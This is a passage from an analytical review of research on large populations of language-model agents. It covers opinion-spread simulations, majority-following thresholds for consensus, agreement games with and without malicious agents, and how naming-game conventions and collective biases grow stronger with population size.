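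Zhang and colleagues did check their agents' behaviour against the recorded movements of 169 Beijing residents. When they replaced the city simulator with a language model that made up destinations and travel times, the agents' movements became much less realistic. A simulator with real distances, like the inventory in Minecraft, gives agents facts that they cannot change by talking. The finding is useful for understanding individual agents, but it doesn't show whether the simulated city would stay orderly at any particular size.

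### Light Society: a billion agents and a stand-in model

Guan, He and colleagues (2025) simulated the largest population so far in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, using a system called Light Society to study how opinions spread. They recorded a language model's responses to sample conversations and trained a much smaller network to predict them, which then replaced most of the calls to the language model. Each agent agrees, disagrees or is neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". The best-connected fifth of agents are influencers, and in each round 1 per cent of them try to sway their neighbours.

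On the unemployment question, the version of the stand-in that best predicted individual responses still differed from the language model by 8.6 percentage points in how often agents changed their minds. But in a check with 10,000 agents, the opinion curves kept the same general shape whether the stand-in handled none of the calls or all of them.

Five runs with a billion agents gave almost identical results. The standard deviation between runs peaked at 0.0038 to 0.0060 per cent of the average, depending on the opinion. This sounds like extraordinary social stability, but averaging alone would produce it. If *N* agents each independently hold an opinion with probability *p*, the relative variation in the total is

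$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

With *p* at one third and a billion agents, this comes to 0.0045 per cent, though this is only a rough check because agents in a network are not independent. Guan and colleagues also ran a million agents with live model calls for half the interactions, and found 38 to 56 times as much variation. They attribute the increase to the live model's randomness, but a population a thousand times smaller would by itself raise the variation about 32-fold.

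The same caution applies to their trust game, in which one agent decides how much money to send to another. As the population grew, the difference between younger and older senders became clearer. But the agents play in pairs, so adding pairs doesn't affect the existing ones and mainly makes the measurement more precise. *YuLan-OneSim*, which describes a simulator for up to 100,000 agents, likewise claims "more stable and reliable simulation results" from scale. *GenSim* also supports 100,000 agents and adds ways to adapt when errors occur during a run.

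Other experiments by Guan and colleagues are more informative about collective behaviour. In one, opinions settled into a narrow range over 5,000 rounds without reaching consensus. In another, 150 agents with memories talked freely about building a city on Mars, and the diversity of their views fell by 36 per cent in seven days. The researchers also placed the same 1,000 agents in six different networks. Over 20 simulated days, the spread of opinions hardly changed where agents had few connections, but it narrowed in the denser networks, where the average opinion also drifted towards scepticism. Since the number of agents was constant, the network caused the difference, probably through the number of contacts per agent. This fits the earlier calculation of how errors spread.

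### Why a working simulator can contain a failing society

| System | Largest population | How it limits model calls | Behaviour compared across sizes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTorch | 8.4 million | Similar agents share answers | Not separately from agent design |
| OASIS | 1 million | Few agents act at each step | Yes, from about 100 to 100,000 |
| AgentSociety | 30,000 | About one call per agent per round | No, only speed |
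| Light Society | 1 billion | A small network replaces most calls | Only in games between pairs |

Engineers judge scaling by whether model calls succeed and rounds finish on time. Those measurements would look the same if the agents were ignoring their laws or, like some in Project Sid, endlessly agreeing with one another. A simulation might even run faster as its society collapsed, because agents that die stop making calls.

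Readers can also make the reverse mistake and blame the agents for a technical failure. Zhang and colleagues' test with 10,000 agents failed when it ran them in 32 parallel groups, because too many model requests failed, but it succeeded with the same number of agents in eight groups.

In the successful tests, the agents barely interacted. A population of 1,000 used the message system about twice per round and a population of 30,000 about 70 to 80 times, or roughly one message for every 400 to 500 agents. The ten rounds also covered only 50 minutes of simulated time, so if disorder spreads through contact, these populations had little opportunity to develop it. Shortcuts in the larger systems also limit the opportunity for disorder. AgentTorch's residents cannot pass on a false belief in conversation, and Light Society's agents have no resources to exhaust or laws to break. Live platforms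 where agents post freely to one another are a harder test.

### Do the agents follow the intended rule?

There is also a more basic objection to these simulations. A researcher may intend agents to follow a certain social rule, such as moving towards the opinions of like-minded neighbours, but a language model may do something else with the instruction. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, a study from Meta, tested this with a rule whose correct result is known. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, each agent's opinion *x* becomes the average of its neighbours' opinions, leaving out any that differ from its own by more than ε:

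$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i,t)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i,t)} x_j(t)$$

where 𝒩(*i*,*t*) is the set of neighbours close enough to count. The language-model version turned each number into a post about free markets or planned economies. Each agent read its neighbours' posts and wrote an updated opinion, which another prompt turned back into a number.

In a group of 20 agents, all connected to one another, 11.8 per cent of opinions were on the wrong side of the debate with the original prompts. In one question, Ju and colleagues had asked whether a post's position was 1, and otherwise recorded −1. When they asked instead whether it was 1 or −1, the error rose to 44.0 per cent. In three groups with fewer connections, the same change raised errors from 9–16 per cent to 18–26 per cent. Removing line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts cut the average error of Llama 3, one of Meta's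 models, from 2.1 to 1.2 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

The reworded question turns finished text into a number, so the agents may have updated their opinions properly and the error may lie in the measurement. That kind of error could also affect OASIS and Project Sid, which relied on language models to score what agents wrote. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording than the ones Ju and colleagues tested, Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Guan and colleagues found a related problem with the later Gemini 2.0 Flash. In conversations about short videos, 30 per cent of agents changed their minds in Chinese and 25 per cent in French, and the difference carried through to the whole population. Adding agents averages out random errors but does not remove an error that every agent shares.

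Builders of large simulations have several answers to such worries. Chopra and colleagues asked the model the same question several times and found that this improved GPT-3.5's results. Repetition reduces random variation, but if the wording pushes every answer the same way, the result is a precise estimate of the wrong probability. Builders also compare their results with real data, as Yang and colleagues did with reposts and Piao and colleagues did with the hurricane. A badly distorted prompt should make the results fit the data less well. But researchers can often adjust other parts of a simulation to improve the fit, as Chopra and colleagues did with the infection rate, and those adjustments can hide mistakes in the agents' behaviour. The most convincing answer comes from Guan and colleagues, who recommend varying the model, language and network and treating the results as hypotheses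 to test on real people, though this concedes much of the objection.

Some problems might remain even with better models. In *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) imagine rebuilding a classic model of how people adopt new products. Each step in the model represents a year, so two agents would have to fit a year of influence into one conversation. If they can talk freely, they may drift into small talk, but if the researcher tells them to reach a decision, that instruction partly determines the outcome. A rule such as "buy after seeing six advertisements" would solve this but make the conversations unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues still think language-model agents suit some simulations, depending on the purpose.

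When a study is about AI agents themselves, it matters less whether they resemble people. Sensitivity to prompt wording still matters, because an effect of population size found with one set of prompts might disappear with another. A sound comparison would therefore repeat the simulations at every population size with each wording.

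## How large a group can grow before it stops agreeing

The effect of population size is easier to isolate in a simple test of agreement than in a simulated city. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) modelled a society using only one list and one question, and ran the same experiment on groups of 10 to 1,000 agents.

### A group of 150 breaks up

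Every agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", and the group begins evenly divided. The software picks an agent at random and shows it every other agent's current opinion, listed under a random name. The prompt calls these other agents "friends" and asks which opinion the agent wants to support. The answer replaces the agent's old opinion, and the software picks another agent.

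The prompt contains no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing. The agents have no memory, and the list leaves out the chosen agent's own current opinion, so an agent can't favor an opinion because it already holds it. Meaningful labels would have spoiled the test, since the models were strongly biased toward "yes" over "no". Even "k" and "z" left a slight bias, which the researchers cancelled out by swapping the labels at random during each run.

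One round consists of as many updates as there are agents. If the group reaches unanimity within ten rounds, it stays together. If not, it splits in two according to the opinions its members hold then, and each part faces a new decision. A group counts as stable once it has stayed whole twice in a row.

A population of 150 agents running on Meta's Llama 3 70B split repeatedly over ten decisions, until only small groups remained. One of the fragments, with 25 agents, quickly became unanimous. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while agents running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo did not agree in any. Llama 3 70B agents moved towards agreement but did not reach it within ten rounds.

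*Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz press release published by AlphaGalileo, misleadingly describes large groups as splitting into factions that each stick to their decision. The split comes from the researchers' rule. The agents have no memory and cannot see their own opinion, so they have no earlier decision to stick to, and individual agents can keep switching sides within a group that fails to agree.

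### The majority force

The state of a group comes down to one number, the average opinion:

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}$$

Here *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of agents holding each opinion. An even split gives *m* = 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. De Marzo and colleagues then measured how likely an agent is to choose the first opinion at each value of *m*, and found that one curve fitted nine of their ten models:

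$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The fitted number β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the opinion most others hold. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at very high β it always joins the majority. (The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.)

Suppose a group is split 60–40, so that *m* is 0.2. With β = 2, an agent joins the larger side 69 per cent of the time, which pushes the split towards 69–31. At 69–31 the probability rises to 82 per cent, so the majority keeps growing. With β = 0.8, an agent at the same 60–40 split joins the larger side only 58 per cent of the time, so the majority shrinks.

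The drift stops when the average opinion reproduces itself:

$$m^* = \tanh(\beta m^*)$$

If β is 1 or less, the only solution is *m*\* = 0, and the group fluctuates around an even split. When β is above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two new solutions appear, one with a majority for each opinion.

These equations are the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom's spin points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others. β corresponds to inverse temperature, so a high β is like a cold magnet, whose spins line up. The model is mean-field, meaning that each unit responds to the average instead of to particular neighbours. This simplifies a real magnet, but these agents do see the whole population.

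### Why 98 per cent agreement counts as failure

With β = 2, *m*\* is about 0.96, so about 2 per cent of agents dissent at any moment, or about one agent in a group of 50 and eleven in a group of 500. If the agents dissent independently, the chance that everyone agrees at a given moment is about one in three for the smaller group and one in 46,000 for the larger. The group of 50 will therefore soon be unanimous at some moment, while the group of 500 would typically take thousands of rounds to get there.

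The same reasoning gives a general threshold. When β is large, the share of dissenters is roughly *e*^(−2β), so their expected number is *N* times that. It falls to one when

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{\ln N}{2}$$

De Marzo and colleagues derive this formula differently, by asking when ordinary fluctuations around *m*\* are large enough to reach unanimity. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.1 for 500. The time needed to agree grows only with the logarithm of *N* above the threshold but exponentially below it, where a large group in practice never agrees.

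The size limit is therefore partly arithmetic. Groups of 50 and 500 agents with β = 2 behave identically and hold the same 98 per cent majority, but only the larger group fails the test. Whether the failure matters depends on what the agents are deciding. Eleven agents could break a shared project by saving files in the wrong format, but they would do no harm by preferring another name for the project.

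Unanimity can also be brief. At β = 2, an agent that sees complete agreement still has a 1.8 per cent chance of choosing the other opinion, so a unanimous group of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of producing a dissenter within one round. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about agents that solve problems together, because a majority vote may reflect coincidental agreement that disappears as the agents keep refining their answers. Collective coherence requires a lasting decision, but De Marzo and colleagues' simulations of a single decision stop as soon as everyone agrees.

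### The critical sizes, then and now

For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the threshold rose. The critical group size, where the two meet, was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. The 2026 journal version, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, also puts the limit for advanced models above 1,000.

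De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with Dunbar's number, a debated limit of roughly 200 people for informal groups. The comparison is loose, because people hold groups together through relationships, language and shared goals, while these agents only read a list. De Marzo told ScienceAlert in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that the results show "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

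The study also reports that the critical size grows exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The evidence is thin because at most eight models support the trend. The fitted line leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose limit is unknown, and the researchers left Claude 3 Opus out of the group-size tests because of its cost. The remaining models come from three companies, so they are not fully independent. GPT-4o is slightly newer than GPT-4 Turbo, yet its limit was about a twelfth as high. With two of the five prompt wordings, Llama 3 70B produced a very different curve that the formula fit poorly, so its limit of 30 may depend partly on the prompt.

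All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and their limits are out of date. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with the original prompt on six models, including newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 reliably followed even weak majorities, with no decline as the list grew. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B showed the earlier pattern.

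Itkin concludes that the first three models have an infinite critical size, but the standard used is more lenient, requiring only that β stay above 1 so that a majority can form. If agreement must be unanimous, a constant β of 1.9 gives a limit of about 45 agents. DeepSeek's groups therefore have either no size limit or quite a low one, depending on whether 97 per cent agreement is enough. The difference in standards probably also explains part of the gap between Itkin's limit for GPT-4o, about 900, and the original limit of 80.

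The original team has found a similar change. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used real opinions such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and added a term *h* for the model's own preference:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

For Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the preference *h* tended to weaken. Both the models and the opinions differ from those in the first study, so it isn't clear which difference explains why β didn't fall. But together with Itkin's results, this suggests that a falling majority force is a weakness of certain models rather than a general property of agent societies.

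### Did the agents miscount, or did they not try to count?

An agent in a group of 500 has to read 499 opinions, and De Marzo and colleagues tested whether large groups fail simply because their members misread such long lists. They gave the models sequences of the letters k and z and asked which was more frequent. In sequences of 501 letters, with each letter making up 40 to 60 per cent, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right 75 per cent of the time, although it was far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at following majorities in the social version of the task. For most models, accuracy changed little with sequence length. The researchers concluded that the decline in β comes from the social nature of the prompt and not from poor counting alone.

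Itkin disagrees, finding that a 75–25 majority posed no difficulty at any group size and that only narrow majorities became harder to follow as the list of opinions grew. When Itkin added the totals for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared. This result is useful because the totals remove the need to tally the list without changing the choice itself.

Another of Itkin's controls is evidence against the misreading theory, although Itkin treats it as support. When asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o did not get worse as the list grew, so it could read a long list when the question required it. It would explain both sets of results if GPT-4o worked out the majority when asked to, but judged it more loosely when asked which opinion it wanted to support. A tally in the prompt would compensate for that looser judgment. In that case, the critical size depends on how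 the software presents the group as well as on the number of agents.

### When agents have instructions to agree

In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) reports that De Marzo expects adding goals or rewards to make coordination easier. Results are less encouraging in experiments where agreement is the stated goal, though these experiments use harder tasks.

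In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, explained its choice to the others and voted on whether to stop. The agents succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds while all of them held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers. No number was better than another, and the prompt told the agents that they would win by converging.

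Even without saboteurs, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with 16, and most failures were timeouts. Size is a plausible cause, but larger groups also had more starting numbers to choose from and more messages to read. Other factors mattered at least as much. The rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Removing a warning that some agents might be malicious, though none were, raised Qwen3-14B's rate from 59.1 to 75.4 per cent, which is more than the difference between groups of 16 and groups of four. Both models are small, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

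Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on the still smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Classical theory says that an algorithm can guarantee agreement among *N* agents, *B* of them malicious, if

$$N \ge 3B + 1$$

With no malicious agents the condition is easily met, yet the honest agents agreed in only 60 to 90 per cent of runs, in batches of ten. In theory, a suitable algorithm exists when the condition holds, but a prompt asking agents to move towards one another is not such an algorithm.

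Anand and Pappas then added a filter from that theory. Before each decision, the software sorted the proposals and removed the *f* lowest and the *f* highest. With *f* = 6, groups with zero, two or four malicious agents agreed in every one of ten runs. Much of the benefit probably comes from leaving so few proposals. When all 15 agents are honest, removing twelve proposals leaves about three from the middle, and every agent sees nearly the same ones.

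The malicious agents in this test proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer saboteur could stay within the range of numbers that honest agents propose. The method also needs options that can be put in order, so it works for numbers but not for software designs.

Agents that discuss a problem may instead agree too often. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle, starting each agent from one participant's initial answer. The agent groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. People who never posted accounted for part of the difference, but a gap remained when Shao compared groups with matched participation. Consensus among the agents did not indicate whether their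 answer was correct.

### Predicting a network from one agent

If a single curve describes an agent, a researcher could measure one agent and calculate what thousands will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this for posts spreading through networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent sees a political post and how many of the accounts it follows have shared it, then decides whether to share it too. An agent that declines decides again whenever more of those accounts share the post.

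They queried the model 200 times for each combination of *s* sharing contacts out of *k*, about two million queries per post. This gave *f*(*s*, *k*), the chance of sharing at a single exposure. An agent may have several exposures, so its chance of having shared by the time *s* contacts have done so is

$$F(s,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{s}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr)$$

For example, an agent with a 20 per cent chance of sharing a post at each of three exposures shares it 49 per cent of the time. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a mean-field theory that groups agents by their number of contacts. The theory closely predicted the results of the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread throughout the network.

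The predictions succeeded largely because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measured probabilities described them almost completely. An agent almost never shared when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts therefore failed, usually by overestimating how easily posts spread. Applying the response from one large group to every agent, in the manner of De Marzo and colleagues, also failed. When the researchers matched agents by the fraction of contacts who had shared, they predicted that the post would spread widely in every network from the smallest start, and when they matched them by the number, they predicted that it would hardly spread.

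Baumann and Starnini consider their finding consistent with a majority force that weakens in larger groups, but the direction is different, because agents with more contacts shared a post after a smaller fraction of those contacts had shared it. The prompt gave the agents an exact tally, so a tally does not remove every effect of group size, at least for mistral:7b, the small model they used. The study covered only one model and four posts, so it is better evidence against assuming that a measurement holds in a new setting than for any general rule about group size.

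Some transfer seems possible. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits a model related to the Curie–Weiss model, in which agents respond to their neighbours on a network. The fitted model predicted group behaviour on new questions and on kinds of network it had not been fitted to. When a question had a correct answer, agents that held it had more influence than agents that were wrong, which the two-letter experiment could not have shown.

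### Smaller groups, fewer neighbours or a better model

Keeping groups below their critical size might help each one agree, but the whole population would still need a way to reach a shared decision. The 150-agent run ended with separate groups that agreed internally but not with one another. A council could connect such groups. For example, six groups of 25 could each send a representative to a council of six, which would keep every group below Llama 3 70B's limit of about 30. De Marzo and colleagues did not test such a structure. Even small groups can fail, as Berdoz and colleagues' groups of four did more than half the time.

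Another approach, which has been tested better, is to limit whom each agent can interact with. Flint and colleagues found that nearly all populations converged in the naming game, where random pairs of agents try to choose the same word. The exceptions were populations running on Llama 3.1 70B. When the words were "old" and "young" or "less" and "more", these populations agreed less often above a certain size. Long lists cannot explain this, because each agent remembers only its last few encounters.

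In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents in networks of 1,000 to 100,000. When any agent could meet any other, the agents never reached consensus with either pair of words. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, they reached consensus with "young" and "old" in every run at every size. With "less" and "more", the same four-neighbour networks reached consensus in only 10 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with larger populations.

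Reshuffling the neighbours before every interaction removed the benefit for "young" and "old". The benefit therefore came from meeting the same partners repeatedly, which lets local agreements form and spread.

Limiting how many others each agent can see slows agreement. With four neighbours, populations running on QwQ-32B took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as fully mixed ones, though with 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long. In the most uneven networks, agents that never changed their word could typically overturn an established convention if they made up 3 per cent of the population and held the best-connected positions. In random positions, they needed to make up 16 per cent. Limiting visibility is therefore safer when a few agents don't hold most of the connections.

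Using a stronger model can also make a large difference. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B raised the success rate by about 52 percentage points, roughly four times the gain from cutting the group from 16 agents to four. The follow-up by De Marzo and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within three families. The larger model usually had the stronger majority force, though the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. A stronger majority force can help or harm, because it pulls agents towards bad majorities as well as good ones. Group size can also change which option wins.

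When agents must choose between equally good options, ordinary software could count their votes and announce the winner at any population size. De Marzo and colleagues left out such a mechanism because they were studying spontaneous agreement, and they note that human societies built institutions to grow larger than informal groups. A vote settles the decision only if the agents then act on it, as Project Sid's villagers did after voting on their tax.

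## When larger groups converge on biased or arbitrary choices

The agreement experiments counted a divided group as a failure, but a group can also agree completely on an option that its members would not have picked alone. In some settings, adding agents makes this more likely. Much of the evidence comes from the naming game, in which agents earn points for choosing the same word as a partner.

### How 24 agents settle on a letter

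Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with 24 agents and ten letters of the alphabet. At each step, the software picks two agents at random and sends each one the rules, the list of letters in a fresh random order, and a record of up to five of that agent's most recent encounters. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; if not, both lose 50.

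The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a population, so it gives each agent a reason to match its next partner but not to seek agreement among all 24. Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still settled on one letter by round 15, while those of the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents reached consensus at a similar speed.

In a two-letter version with Llama 3.1 70B, agents kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time when their first choice matched their partner's, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time when it did not. A letter with a small lead therefore produces more matches, which increases its lead.

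Some letters won far more often than others, even though every letter carried the same reward, and the favourites differed between models. To test whether individual agents' preferences explained this, Ashery and colleagues looked at what agents chose before they had any memories. Given only Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. M's share was still neutral after one encounter, at 48.7 per cent, but rose to 56.3 per cent after two, and M usually went on to win.

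The preference comes from how the model responds to particular histories. Suppose one agent plays Q against M, then M against Q, while a second plays M against Q, then Q against M. Both have failed twice and seen each letter equally often. If the labels made no difference, the first agent would choose M next as often as the second chose Q. But both leaned towards M. The first chose M 55 per cent of the time, and the second chose Q only 15 per cent of the time.

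"Without individual bias" therefore means without bias in an agent's first choice. The model still has a bias towards M, but it appears only after an agent has a history, so a test on an agent with an empty memory will miss it.

### Had the models read about this game before?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the agents had developed a convention spontaneously. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and found that most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it. The agents might be reproducing behaviour from research they had seen in training.

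In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that every model they queried treated the game as having one opponent. Advice to stick with the first successful letter makes sense for two players, but in a population it would leave different pairs using different letters. To reach a consensus, the agents must have kept adapting to new partners.

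The objection matters a good deal if the agents are supposed to stand in for people, but less if the subject is AI agents themselves, which will bring the same training data to any real task. Knowledge of coordination games does make the consensus less surprising, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that researchers have known since the 1990s that rewards for matching produce conventions. The collective bias is the more interesting result, because knowledge of coordination games can't explain why M should beat Q.

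### A few stubborn agents

Populations normally kept a letter once they had settled on it. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly they held to it by adding a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. These agents caused only occasional mismatches when their share of the population was below a critical level, but above that level the whole population adopted their letter.

The critical share of committed agents ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent for Llama 2 70B. The 2 per cent figure represents one agent in a population of 48. In comparable experiments with people, the critical share was about 25 per cent. The share depended heavily on which letter the population already held, because it took more committed agents to replace the letter that usually won. Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

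The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on the network. On Passaro and colleagues' most uneven networks, a minority in the least connected positions typically had to make up 35 per cent of the population, about thirteen times as many agents as in the best-connected positions. Tests in which any agent can meet any other may also make a convention look safer than it is. In populations running on Microsoft's Phi-4, randomly placed committed agents typically had to make up 29 per cent of the population to overturn the stronger word in such tests, but only 13 per cent when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Llama populations showed the opposite pattern.

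Stubborn agents can have a lasting influence on a group even after they are removed. In experiments with real opinions, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, all running on Gemma 3 27B, which normally favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The group switched to "biological sex classification" and stayed there after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. When the options were renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

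The formula from the agreement experiments explains the difference. There, β was the majority force and *h* the model's own preference. A group can remain trapped on the option it likes less only if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

The limit is 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so a stronger majority force, which lets larger groups reach unanimity, also lets a group get stuck against a stronger preference. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped groups "misaligned", by which they mean that a group has departed from its own usual preference, which may not be the better one.

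### From two agents to a million

To isolate the effect of population size, Flint and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers from the letter experiments, varied the number of agents and kept everything else the same. They used two-word games with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. The populations ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's announcement for City St George's, University of London.

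Such large populations are affordable because the simulated agents draw their words from stored tables of the model's answer probabilities, and the tables can cover every case because there are few possible memories. Each encounter has four possible outcomes (either word from the agent, either word from its partner), and an agent remembers at most five encounters. The number of possible memories is therefore

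$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1365$$

In smaller populations, the simulations closely matched runs with the live model.

In populations of 24 agents, interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a model's initial preference. Individual Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" even more reliably. In other cases, agents began neutral and the population developed a preference, as with "African" over "White". Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but their populations usually settled on "gay". A standard model of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed preference, predicts only the strengthening effect.

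The reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested one agent or a team of five would not have seen it. The outcome also differed between models. Individual agents on all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet QwQ and Phi-4 populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

As populations grew, the favoured word won more and more often. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the results were:

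| Agents | Share of agreeing runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | About 100% |

Every combination of model and words had a critical population size above which all populations that reached consensus chose the same word. This size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". De Marzo and colleagues' critical size is instead the size above which groups stop reaching unanimity.

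### Why small groups are noisy

In a group of three, the first match can decide which word the group adopts. Two agents happen to say the same word and keep saying it, and the third soon adopts it, before the model's bias towards the other word has time to take effect. In a group of 1,000, many pairs make their first choices before any word can take over, and the effects of chance mostly cancel out.

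Luck quickly loses influence as groups grow, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each agent picks its first word by tossing a fair coin, and the favoured word wins whenever at least 45 per cent of agents start with it. The favoured word misses that threshold in about 38 per cent of groups of 10, 14 per cent of groups of 100, and less than 0.1 per cent of groups of 1,000, even though the agents behave identically at all three sizes.

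Flint and colleagues' mean-field theory takes this to the limit of an infinite population, where chance disappears altogether. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*. It changes according to

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k$$

The sum counts agents that gain memory *k* through a new encounter, where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The last term counts agents that lose it. The equation is deterministic, so a population that starts with empty memories always follows the same path to the same result.

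The theory also explains why populations settle on one word rather than the other. In some cases, a consensus on the losing word is unstable, so a few deviations are enough to send the population to the favoured word. In other cases, either consensus would be stable once everyone had adopted it, but a population with empty memories starts from a state that leads to the favoured word. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, which explains why large populations never agreed on either word.

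This is one of the clearest size effects in the field, and it makes larger groups more orderly. That doesn't mean the outcome is worse, since both words earn the same points and Flint and colleagues make no claim about which outcome is desirable. Predictability also helps with testing, because one large run shows what every large run will do. The risk is that someone runs a pilot with ten agents, sees mixed results, and assumes that ten thousand agents will also produce mixed results.

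The study's simulations use only measurements of single agents, which suggests that single-agent testing can predict these group outcomes, although Quadir writes that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal" them. Testing an agent only at the start of the game is not enough. But outside a two-word game, no one can list every history an agent might have, so running the group may be the only practical test.

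*In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that the winning word above the critical size is "social scaffolding" and not a norm by its criteria, because the word no longer varies between runs. This holds when conditions are fixed, but changing the network can change the winner. With GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he", Passaro and colleagues found that larger populations settled on one word more consistently, but which word won depended on the network. "She" won every fully mixed run with more than 1,000 agents. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

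The models are now old, and the prompt had agents answer before giving reasons, so newer models that reason first might behave differently. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents exchanged short messages. Collective bias appeared again and grew with population size, but they have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

### Song charts that depend on early luck

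In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment that put participants into separate "worlds" where they could download the same 48 songs by unknown bands. In some worlds, participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. An early lead in those worlds could turn a song of modest appeal into a hit.

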